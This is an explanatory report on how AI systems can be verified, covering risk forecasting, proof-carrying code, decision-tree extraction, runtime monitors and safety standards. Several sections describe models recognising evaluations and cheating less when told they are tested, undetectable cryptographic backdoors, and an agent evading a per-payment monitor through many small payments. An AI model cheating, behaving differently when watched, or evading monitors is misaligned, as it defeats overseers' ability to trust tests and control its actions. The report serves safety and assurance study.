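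They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the set sizes they tried, the forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because that takes a single forward pass. In a smaller experiment with complete sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

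Small risks also add up. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

The forecasts are not guaranteed to be right, as Nazeri and colleagues point out. They rely on the line continuing beyond the data, which it might not do if a type of query is too rare to appear in the test set. Jones and colleagues forecast no more than three orders of magnitude ahead and assumed queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Within those limits, the method gives a developer an early warning that the 3/N bound can't provide.

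### Systems that recognise tests

All these methods assume that the system behaves in use as it does in tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines *evaluation awareness* as an AI system's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. In one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, December 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

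A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing its behaviour. There is less evidence on whether models change their behaviour than on whether they consider the question. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they tend to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it. peralice calls this work tentative, as it took a few days and covered a single task.

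Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. According to cheema, Anthropic reported that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's automated audits, internal signs of test awareness were connected to a choice the model made. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

If a model recognises a share a of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other (1 − a)N tests provide information about its behaviour in use, so the statistical bound becomes 3/((1 − a)N). If a is 0.9, this is ten times weaker. If the model recognises every test, there is no bound, and more tests of the same kind do not help. Drawing tests from records of real use makes them harder to recognise, but someone has to collect those records first, and dangerous situations are rare in them.

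Conventional code can also behave differently in tests. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the full emissions controls only during tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers later found the mechanism in the engine software. Once such a mechanism is found in code, people can read exactly what triggers it and remove it. For a language model, they can so far only estimate from its internal values how often recognising a test affects its choices.

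### Behaviour that testing cannot find

Someone who trains a model for others can also plant a hidden behaviour in it, called a *backdoor*. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier and finds it accurate. But the company has built it so that a tiny change to an application, such as changing the last digits of the requested amount, always gets the loan approved. The company can then sell these changes to applicants.

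Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody can feasibly find it by testing. The construction uses a *digital signature*, a number that anyone can check against a message but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier treats part of the input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Finding an input on which the two differ would mean forging a signature, which cryptographers believe no feasible computation can do.

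The 3/N bound still holds for such a classifier. Valid signatures practically never occur by chance, so the failure rate in ordinary use is almost zero. But the bound doesn't apply to the people who buy the secret changes, because they are not a random sample of applicants.

This first result covers testers who see only the model's answers. A tester with access to the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. For some simple types of model, such as a network with a single hidden layer of random weights, Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result that holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can distinguish the resulting model from one trained without tampering.

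So no efficient method can always certify that a classifier is robust, because a backdoored classifier can look identical to a robust one even though a small change to any input can make it misclassify that input. This is compatible with the proofs about ACAS Xu, because the theorem doesn't rule out complete verifiers that may take exponential time, which is often practical for a small network.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to disarm a backdoor without finding it. A trainer could prove that it followed the agreed procedure with honestly chosen random numbers, but this takes considerably more computing than training alone. The bank could train the classifier a little further itself, but the researchers show that the signature backdoor can survive this. Adding random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, works only if the bank knows how large the attacker's changes can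 be.

At least one attacker has used the same trick in conventional code. In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund found a backdoor in xz-utils, the package that contains liblzma. The backdoor ran commands on affected servers only if they were signed with a secret key, so nobody without the key could have triggered it by testing. Freund noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to the library. The attacker had hidden the malicious code in compressed test files, so reading the ordinary source files would have revealed little. But once Freund had found it, other people could analyze the code and work out what it did. An attempt to prove that the compiled library did only what a complete specification allowed would have failed, even if nobody had suspected a backdoor.

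## Checking the output instead of the system

People can often verify what a large language model produces, even though nobody can yet verify the model itself. Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it, and the result of the check doesn't depend on where the answer came from.

Finding two factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order means dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until the 23rd prime, 83, works. Checking the answer takes one multiplication: 83 × 97 = 8,051. The gap between the work of finding the factors and the work of checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored RSA-250, which has 250 digits, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing time on a single processor core. A laptop can multiply the two factors in less than a thousandth of a second.

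An unreliable source can waste the checker's time with wrong answers or give no answer, but it can't get a wrong answer accepted. Its quality affects how often people get an answer, while the correctness of accepted answers depends only on the check.

The check must reject trivial answers such as 1 × 8,051, which is a correct multiplication but doesn't help. Multiplication also can't confirm a report that a number has no factors other than 1 and itself, because there is nothing to multiply. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate of being prime, but this needed a separate mathematical idea. The same imbalance arises in network verification, where a counterexample is easier to check than a proof that none exists.

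### Proof-carrying code

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied this idea to programs from untrusted sources. Its example was packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic an application receives. Filters are fastest when they run inside the operating system's kernel, but a faulty one could do great damage there. Necula and Lee had the supplier attach a proof that the filter was safe, which removed the need to check its behaviour every time it ran.

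Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), describes the general method:

1. The consumer, who will run the program, publishes a safety policy. It states which operations are allowed and what must be true when the program starts and ends.
2. The producer writes the program and supplies its loop invariants. Software turns the program and the policy into a logical formula, the *verification condition*, whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
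3. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof along with the program.
4. The consumer computes the formula again from the program it received, and checks that the proof proves it.
5. The program can then run any number of times without further safety checks.

Tampering with the program or its proof nearly always makes the check fail. If the altered version still passes, it is safe too. The consumer therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the program. The one-time check took 1 to 3 milliseconds for the packet filters, which ran faster than filters with conventional protection. Necula and Lee found that the main difficulty was producing the proofs.

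The consumer still has to trust the policy, the proof checker and the software that computes the formula. In one later system this software had 23,000 lines of C, and a bug in it could have led the checker to accept a proof of the wrong formula.

The policy can also require much less than the program is meant to do. Necula's main example is a function that adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires it to read only valid memory and return an integer, but not to return the sum, so a function that returned 0 for every list would pass.

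### A proof that nobody has read

The most striking proof that a language model has helped to find so far is that of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that every zero of this function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, without an accompanying paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes an archive of 175,187 files, with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. A prose draft had run past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it.

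A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Volunteers put this statement in a separate file, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Several proof checkers accepted the export, including two verified ones, con-leche and con-ron. The export is plain data, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with this step.

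The Riemann hypothesis, as Mathlib states it, is now known to follow from Lean's three standard axioms. This conclusion doesn't require Claude to be reliable or Alpöge to understand the argument, and he has written that he hasn't mastered large parts of it. The check doesn't cover the unpublished prose draft.

The check also gives no insight into the proof. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

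The proof shows that Claude can contribute to mathematics of this difficulty when working with an expert. It doesn't guarantee that Claude's next answer will be correct. It also doesn't show how many attempts failed first, or whether Claude would admit to a gap in an argument that no software could check. People verified a set of files, and the claim about those files would be just as strong if Claude were wrong about almost everything else.

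### Programs with proofs from a language model

The same approach works for software. A language model writes a program and a proof that it meets its specification, and a proof checker checks the proof. People then run the program without the model, so the model's behavior on other occasions doesn't affect it. As with any proof, the specification and the proof checker still have to be right.

OSS-Verify used this approach on existing libraries. For new programs, in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models thousands of formal specifications and had them write both the code and the proof. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean. Models have improved a great deal since then. These rates differ from accuracy on an ordinary test because a failure leaves the user with no program rather than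 a wrong one.

This works for tasks that a person or a model can write a program for. When only a trained network can do the task, researchers have tried to turn the network into a program.

### Extracting a program from a network

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) replaced networks that control games and simulated machines with decision trees. A *decision tree* is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, such as "is the ball more than 12 units from the left?", that leads to an action. The path to each action is a short list of inequalities, which an SMT solver can handle much more easily than a network.

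Their method, VIPER, trains the tree on the network's decisions:

1. Play the game and record the situations that come up. The network plays the first round, and the latest tree plays every later one.
2. Label each situation with the action that the network would choose.
3. Give more weight to situations where a mistake would be costly.
4. Train a new tree on all the examples so far, and repeat.

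The weight in step 3 is V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the network's estimate of total future reward from situation s, and Q(s, a) is its estimate if action a is taken first. In Atari Pong, the weight is small when the ball is far away, because a wrong move matters little, and large when the ball is about to arrive, because a wrong move loses the point. With these weights, a tree of 769 nodes played the game perfectly, while an older method without them needed 7,967 nodes.

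| Task | Nodes in tree | Score (maximum or network's score) | What the researchers proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atari Pong, from positions and speeds instead of pixels | 769 | 21 (maximum 21) | Local robustness around five situations |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 (maximum 250) | Never loses, after a repair |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 (maximum 200) | The pole stays up for ten steps, in an approximate model |
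| Balancing a pole on a cart that stays in place | 3 | 200 (maximum 200) | Returns to upright from nearby positions, in an approximate model |
| Running with a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" | 9,757 | 4,014 (network 4,189) | Nothing |

The robustness proofs for Atari Pong took under three seconds each. For a comparable network, Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the same situations and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

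The proof for simplified Pong uses a form of loop invariant. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so a ball that starts in the top half must return there within 40 steps unless the player misses it. A solver can check those 40 steps for every starting position at once. If the ball always returns to the top half, the same argument applies again, so the player never loses.

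At first the proof failed because the paddle moved back and forth when the ball started near the edge of the screen, and could miss it. The original network didn't make this mistake, so the extraction had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues fixed it by adding one node to the tree, and the solver then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The proof applies only to the tree. The network may have other faults that nobody has found, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the tree.

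Later work has extended and criticised VIPER. *MAVIPER* (2022) adapts it to games with several players. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that smaller trees can perform as well as VIPER's. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't follow the deep trees VIPER produces. This is a problem for anyone who wants to understand the controller, but a solver can still verify such trees.

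Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extracted ordinary Python code from recurrent networks, which read a list one element at a time and update a set of internal numbers after each. Their method, MIPS, trains the smallest network it can find that does a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights. It looks for a pattern in the internal numbers, such as a few tight clusters, and searches for a short formula that describes how those numbers change with each element.

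In a network trained to add binary numbers, the internal numbers formed four clusters, which is as many as two bits can represent. One bit was the next digit of the answer and the other was the carry. With clearer variable names, the core of the extracted program is:

```
digit = carry ^ s ^ t
carry = (carry + s + t) > 1
```

Here s and t are the next digits of the two numbers, starting from the right, and ^ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Adding 3 and 1, or 011 and 001, produces the digits 0, 0 and 1 in that order from the right, which makes 100 in binary, or 4. Michaud and colleagues then proved in Dafny that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. Before that, the evidence for the network was a perfect score on test examples of fixed length.

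MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 and failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. MIPS did well on sums of recent numbers and operations on bits, but it solved only one of the six tasks on addition modulo a fixed number and none of the three on finding the most common number so far. It also failed to extract a program that tracks the largest number so far, which is what the short array program does.

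The tasks were easy for this purpose because Michaud and colleagues had left out every task that a network hadn't learned perfectly. In some failures, noise put a few wrong entries into the table of the network's behaviour, so no simple formula fitted it. In others, the network stored information in continuous quantities instead of separate clusters. Larger networks are likely to have both problems. The closest proposal for language models, Agarwal and colleagues' weighted automata, is still untested.

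### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes making such methods the basis of AI safety. Neural networks would discover knowledge and algorithms, but the powerful systems people deploy would mostly be conventional programs with proofs of safety. Other AI systems would extract these programs from networks, or language models would write them directly. Humans would control the specifications, and AI could write the code and the proof but not the proof checker. Hardware would run only programs with a valid proof. This extends Necula's idea from one kernel to society's most dangerous machines, including laboratories, weapons and the GPUs that run AI.

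They argue that replacing networks with code needn't reduce performance, because a network's advantage is that it can learn, and after training it is just one way to carry out a calculation. VIPER's trees support this for small tasks. But a forward pass is already a program, and translating it into Python helps only if the result has a structure that proofs can use. Nobody has shown that what a language model has learned about a subject like medicine can be put in such a form.

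They also argue that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, because a computer has finitely many states, and that a sufficiently powerful AI might find that way. The first claim is correct if a proof is allowed to check every state, but such a proof could be far too long for anyone to write. Failing to find a proof is therefore weak evidence that a system is unsafe.

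Some researchers doubted the idea long before the proposal. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel, who suspected that a provably safe general AI would need infeasible amounts of computing power, and that a revision of physics could make the proof irrelevant. It also includes the view that proving anything non-trivial about extremely complex systems is most likely impossible. After OSS-Verify, that view looks too pessimistic for code. Proofs have become easier to produce, much as Tegmark and Omohundro predicted, but the problems of hardware, extraction from large networks and specifying "safe" remain largely unsolved.

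### Monitors that can take over

If a learned controller is too valuable to replace, engineers can check each of its actions just before it happens. The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines three parts:

- an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified
- a simple backup controller, which engineers have verified
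- a monitor, which switches to the backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe

Suppose a learned controller drives a car towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. If the car's speed is v and its brakes slow it at a rate b, it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. The learned controller proposes to accelerate at a rate a for a short time t. The monitor allows this only if

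d ≥ vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b).

The first two terms are the distance the car covers while accelerating, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 metres per second, with b = 5, a = 2 and t = 0.1 seconds, the right-hand side is 42.8 metres. The monitor allows the action at 45 metres and brakes at 42.

The invariant is that the car always has room to stop. Allowed actions preserve it because they satisfy the inequality. Braking preserves it because each metre the car travels while braking reduces its stopping distance by a metre. The car therefore never hits the obstacle, whatever the learned controller proposes, and the proof doesn't depend on how that controller works.

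Aviation has used this design for decades. Sha (2001), in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, explained that the Boeing 777's sophisticated flight controller had to stay within the range that a simpler secondary controller, based on the older 747's, could handle. In 2017 the standards body ASTM published F3269, a standard for using this design to bound the behaviour of complex functions in unmanned aircraft. Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, applied that standard to a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft. In their demonstration, the aircraft stayed safe despite defects in the network.

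The braking proof assumes that the monitor knows d, v and b. Radar can measure the distance to a large object ahead, but a self-driving car also has to know where the lanes are and whether a shape is a pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, explain that the car gets this information from learned perception. If that information is wrong, a monitor that uses it can approve an action that leads to a collision, even if the monitor itself has no bugs.

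One solution is to give the monitor its own simple sensor and a narrow job, such as preventing forward collisions on highways at speeds below 80 miles an hour. But such a monitor can brake unnecessarily, and hard braking can cause a crash from behind. Even if it wrongly intervened only once in a million checks, a monitor that checks ten actions a second would stop the car about every 28 hours of driving.

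Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a layer between the main system and the emergency brake. If the main system classifies an object as an empty cardboard box and plans to drive over it, the middle layer could treat the object as a possible hazard and change lanes early. This layer would also use machine learning, so nobody could fully verify it. But it would only serve to make emergency braking rarer, and the verified brake would still be there if the middle layer failed.

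### Where checking fails

For many tasks, there is no quick and easy way to check the output. A person can confirm in minutes that a delivery route visits every address, but confirming that no shorter route exists may be as hard as finding the shortest one. A doctor who wants to check a language model's diagnosis may have to examine the patient again. The outcome of a ten-year investment plan won't be clear for ten years. A second language model can check an answer with little effort, but it is as hard to verify as the first. Bloomfield and Rushby see some value in such reviews when the reviewer works differently from the original, for example by logical deduction from a model that people wrote, because the two are then less likely to make the same mistake.

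A monitor can also approve every action and miss the harm they do together. If a monitor only limits each payment to $100, an AI agent can still empty an account with a thousand payments. Keeping a running total solves that problem, but some harms can't be tracked that way. Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that watches a program and stops it can enforce only rules whose violation becomes visible at a definite point in a single run. Such a monitor can enforce a $1,000 spending limit, but not a rule against treating applicants differently because of their race, since whether a refusal breaks that rule depends on what the system would have decided about someone else.

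Finally, an answer can pass the check without serving its purpose. Bastani and colleagues' first controller for the stationary cart got a perfect score, but it didn't reliably return the pole to upright, because the score required only that the pole not fall too far. They had to train a new tree from a different teacher. The Xena Project describes a paper from OpenAI's October release that claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, so checking the code would not establish the conjecture.

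## Whether systems can be ranked by verifiability

People commonly rank conventional code as the easiest to verify, narrow learned models second and general language models last. Strictly, this means that every program is easier to verify than every narrow model, and every narrow model easier than every language model. Much of the evidence supports this order. Proofs about code can cover inputs of any length, most proofs about networks cover a region of inputs, and proofs about language models cover one prompt or a short list of prompts.

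The strict claim is false because the kinds of system overlap. Someone could copy the 13,305 parameters of an ACAS Xu network into a C program as constants and write out the multiplications as instructions. That program would be conventional code but no easier to verify than the network.

The ranking also depends on whether one compares the best or the worst examples. The best-verified programs have far stronger guarantees than any network. In principle, however, the hardest programs are harder to verify than the hardest networks. By Rice's theorem, no method settles every question about every program, whereas complete methods exist for ReLU networks of any size, even if they may take impossibly long.

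### Six ways to compare systems

Verifiability combines at least six things: which properties people can state, how much of the input domain a guarantee covers, how strong the guarantee is, how large its trusted base is, how much work it takes, and whether it still holds after the system is updated. The table gives good results for each kind of system, but many individual systems do much worse.

| | Conventional code | Narrow learned model | General language model |
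| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Properties people can state | No crashes, for any program; full behaviour, for some | Rules for some regions; local robustness | Whatever an automatic test can detect in an answer |
| Inputs covered | All, even of unlimited length | A region, or everything close to one input | One prompt, or a short closed list |
| Strength | Certain | Certain for small networks, mostly statistical for large ones | Certain bounds on a probability for one prompt, statistical for more |
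| Trusted base, besides the specification | Model of the machine, small proof kernel | Model of the arithmetic, large verifier | Probabilities that the server reports, or the choice of samples |
| Cost | Minutes to person-years | Seconds, or no answer at all | About two minutes of computing per prompt |
| After an update | Redo the changed parts | Redo everything | Redo everything |

The last row needs some explanation. A programmer who fixes a bug usually changes a few lines. If the proof consists of contracts for separate functions, only the changed function needs a new proof, as long as it still satisfies its old contract. Retraining a network usually changes every weight, so the old proof no longer applies.

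This advantage is smaller than it looks. A proof about a compiled program, like those of OSS-Verify, no longer applies if a newer compiler produces different instructions from the same source. Re-proving one function can be slow. The agents that verified liblzma took 70 days for 22 functions, or about three days each. By contrast, at the typical speeds of the 2026 competition, a verifier can redo all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks in about nine minutes, without anyone writing a proof.

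A network's guarantee can also lapse when its weights haven't changed, because different software rounds the results differently. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small margin. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could therefore prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any margin on the inputs and fixed the exact version of the software that evaluates counterexamples. These changes make the competition's results reproducible, but they don't protect a company that updates its own software.

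For a language model, further training or a different sampling temperature invalidates every certificate. Redoing BEAVER's bounds for 300 prompts takes about ten hours.

### Old code, large trees and small menus

A bank's accounts program might have ten million lines of code, written over forty years. The requirement that a transfer between two accounts leave their total unchanged is easy to state, but to prove it, someone would have to find all the code that can alter a balance and reason about every order in which transfers can overlap. By contrast, a solver can prove the head-on property for a 13,305-parameter collision network in about three seconds.

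The program's length is only part of the reason. At seL4's ratio of 23 lines of proof per line of code, ten million lines of code would need 230 million lines of proof, not far above the 180 million Claude wrote for OSS-Verify. But those 180 million lines make up separate proofs about much smaller, single-threaded programs. The bank's program would have tens of millions of instructions, any of which might affect the same balance. Code that nobody wrote with proof in mind would also need more proof per line than seL4 did.

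A large decision tree complicates the ranking in a different way. The tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted for the simulated half-cheetah has 9,757 nodes, of which 4,879 are leaves that choose an action. Despite the tree's size, a rule about single decisions, such as "never push backwards when the body leans this far", is easy to check. Each leaf corresponds to a box of inputs, so a program can test whether the box of any leaf that chooses the forbidden action overlaps the region in the rule. Two boxes overlap exactly when their ranges overlap for every input, so the whole check takes a fraction of a second.

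Bastani and colleagues nevertheless proved nothing about this tree. A proof that the half-cheetah never flips over would have to cover a long run of decisions and combine them with the physics of a running body. Forty steps allow up to 4,879^40 sequences of leaves, more than 10^147. The same tree is therefore among the easiest learned systems to verify for one property and infeasible to verify for another.

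Combining trees makes even single decisions hard to check. Many practical systems add up the votes of a hundred trees or more, and a hundred trees with 64 leaves each have up to 64^100, or about 10^180, combinations of leaves. Alex Kantchelian, Doug Tygar and Anthony Joseph showed in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2016) that finding the smallest change to an input that alters such a system's answer is NP-hard, so the worst case is about as hard as it is for neural networks.

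Language models are at the other end of the usual ranking. Suppose a company lets customers send one only 20 fixed prompts, and its software restricts each answer to a single token, A, B, C or D. At temperature zero, 20 forward passes, one per prompt, show everything the system can do. If the software samples instead, they give the exact probability of each answer. Either way, the guarantee covers every possible input, which is more than anyone can prove about the bank's program.

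A menu doesn't have to be tiny for every prompt to be checked, but there is a limit. A form with ten questions and five options each produces 5^10, or about 9.8 million, prompts. At a hundred prompts a second, checking them all takes 27 hours. With twenty questions, it takes 30,000 years. Adding one free-text box puts the system back among the hardest to verify, except for the property that its answer is always A, B, C or D. That property depends only on the blocking software, which is conventional code, so it can be proved for every possible prompt without analyzing the model.

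### When one system is at least as verifiable as another

These cases suggest a definition. Score each system on the six dimensions, writing v_k(A) for the score of system A on dimension k. Then A is *at least as verifiable* as B if

v_k(A) ≥ v_k(B) for every k from 1 to 6,

and *more verifiable* if, in addition, at least one of these inequalities is strict. If A is at least as verifiable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as verifiable as C. But the definition leaves some pairs without any order, which is why mathematicians would call this ranking *partial*.

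Neither the bank's program nor the collision network is at least as verifiable as the other. The network takes less work to verify, and the verification can cover more, since a proof about its behaviour as a whole is feasible. The program does better on the properties people can state. The bank knows the exact rule for calculating interest, so if the program has a function for this, people can prove that it follows the rule for every amount. The proof still holds if the rest of the program changes. No part of the network has a rule of its own to be checked against, and nobody has a complete rule for which advisory is right.

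Adding up the six scores would rank every pair, but the ranking would depend on how much each dimension counts. A regulator who approves a device once every ten years cares little about updates, while a company that retrains its model every week cares a great deal.

Systems can be hard to rank even on a single dimension. If people can prove properties 1 and 2 of one system and properties 2 and 3 of another, neither set contains the other. Comparison is easier when the task and the property are fixed. For the head-on property of ACAS Xu, the usual order holds. The check of the lookup tables would cover every encounter if it included a few more grid points around the edge of the region. Verifying the networks takes a specialised solver, and the result depends on trusting that solver's rounded arithmetic. Nobody has proved the property for a seven-billion-parameter language model that reads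 a description of the encounter.

The usual order is therefore a fair guide for comparing systems that do the same job, but a poor one for comparing unrelated systems used in different places. Standards bodies routinely have to compare unrelated systems and have mostly avoided relying on a single ranking.

### The ISO/IEC classes

The most general official scheme is *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), or TR 5469, which the two international standards bodies published in January 2024. It covers *functional safety*, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control and protection systems working correctly. One such system is the circuit that stops a factory press when a hand is in the way. According to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards did not yet deal with AI, and some prohibited it. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted the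 text unchanged under the same title.

The scheme sorts technology into three classes:

- Class I: developers can build and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify extra requirements and methods that make up the difference.
- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows methods that would make up the difference.

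It grades the use of the technology separately. The examples here apply its six levels to the press.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions | A network decides when to stop the press |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make decisions | A network looks for wear in the stopping circuit |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions | A language model writes part of the stopping program |
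| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A language model writes the program that displays the circuit's condition |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A network schedules work so that the press has to stop less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network in an isolated computer predicts orders |

At level D, existing standards are sufficient for every class. At the other five levels, Class I technology follows existing standards, Class II needs the additional methods, and the scheme has no way to reduce the risk of Class III enough. Systems that keep learning while in use are acceptable only at level D.

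These classes come closer to measuring verifiability than any other official grades, but they do not rank kinds of system. A class depends on whether known methods can provide the properties a particular application needs, and parts of one component can belong to different classes. For example, the C++ libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the deep learning model itself is, according to the text, more likely to be Class II or III.

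The scheme does not assign language models a class. By its definitions, a model that decides from free-text reports whether to stop the press would be Class III, because nobody has methods that could establish the necessary properties. A model behind a 20-prompt menu could reasonably be Class II. The scheme is less clear when a language model writes a program and a machine-checked proof for it, a use that counts as usage level B. A checked proof should matter more than which tool wrote the program, but developers would have to argue this for each case.

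TR 5469 contains guidance but no binding requirements. The certification company Nemko notes that the document doesn't connect its classes to *safety integrity levels*, the numerical grades that functional safety engineers use for how reliable a protection system must be. A successor, TS 22440, is in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, says TS 22440 covers all types of AI technology unless a passage specifies otherwise, with particular detail on machine learning. It therefore includes language models but doesn't give them their own category. The committee draft of Part 3, which will be devoted to examples, closed for voting and comments on 11 April 2026.

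### Aviation's ceilings

Aircraft engineers grade software by the damage its failure could do. This grade, the *development assurance level*, runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Conventional code can qualify for any of these levels under existing standards.

SAE International and EUROCAE have a joint standard for machine learning, which SAE publishes as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. Their presentation to the US aviation regulator, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), explains that developers first assess a system's hazards as usual. They cannot use the standard if the learned component would need an assurance level above C. At level C and below, they have to produce more evidence the more serious the effect of a failure. The first issue also covers only models that developers train on labelled examples and then leave unchanged in service.

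The standard therefore grades both technology and use. In effect, it keeps the usual ranking of code above learned models by allowing code to be used where a failure could do more harm. The committee says it set the ceiling because of uncertainty about a new technology. The ceiling is also close to the limit of what testing can establish. Level C corresponds to "major" failures, which regulators expect at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/N bound, showing this takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or about four months with a hundred copies of a system running. Level B requires a failure rate a hundred times lower, which would take the same hundred copies 34 years to show.

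General language models almost certainly fall outside the first issue. Developers train them mainly to predict unlabelled text and usually apply reinforcement learning afterwards. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue.

Even the first issue of ED-324 is late. A ballot that closed in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting reports on use cases and on reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

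In a September conference paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) describes four levels of AI based on the human role. At level 0, AI gathers and analyses information without interacting with a user. At level 1 it assists a person, at level 2 it makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention.

These levels do not measure verifiability, and a higher-level system can be easier to verify than a lower-level one. A system that handles only 20 possible situations, choosing one of four actions in each without supervision, is level 3, although anyone can check it completely in seconds. A chatbot that advises mechanics in open conversation is level 1. EASA therefore uses the levels together with a second scale for the consequences of failure. It also wants the amount of evidence to depend on how much people rely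 on the system. A tool may need no approval of its own if something else fully and independently verifies its outputs, which is the principle behind proof-carrying code.

EASA published its first formal proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a trade article, says that the proposal covers levels 1 and 2. The proposal excludes any system whose failure could be catastrophic, any system that learns while in use, and *hybrid AI* with a high impact on safety. Hybrid AI combines machine learning with explicit logic or stored knowledge. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from the agency, appears to give language models as an example of hybrid AI, in which case the proposal could still cover them in low-impact uses. But the trade article also lists generative AI among the technologies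 to be covered later, so it is unclear whether the proposal covers language models at all.

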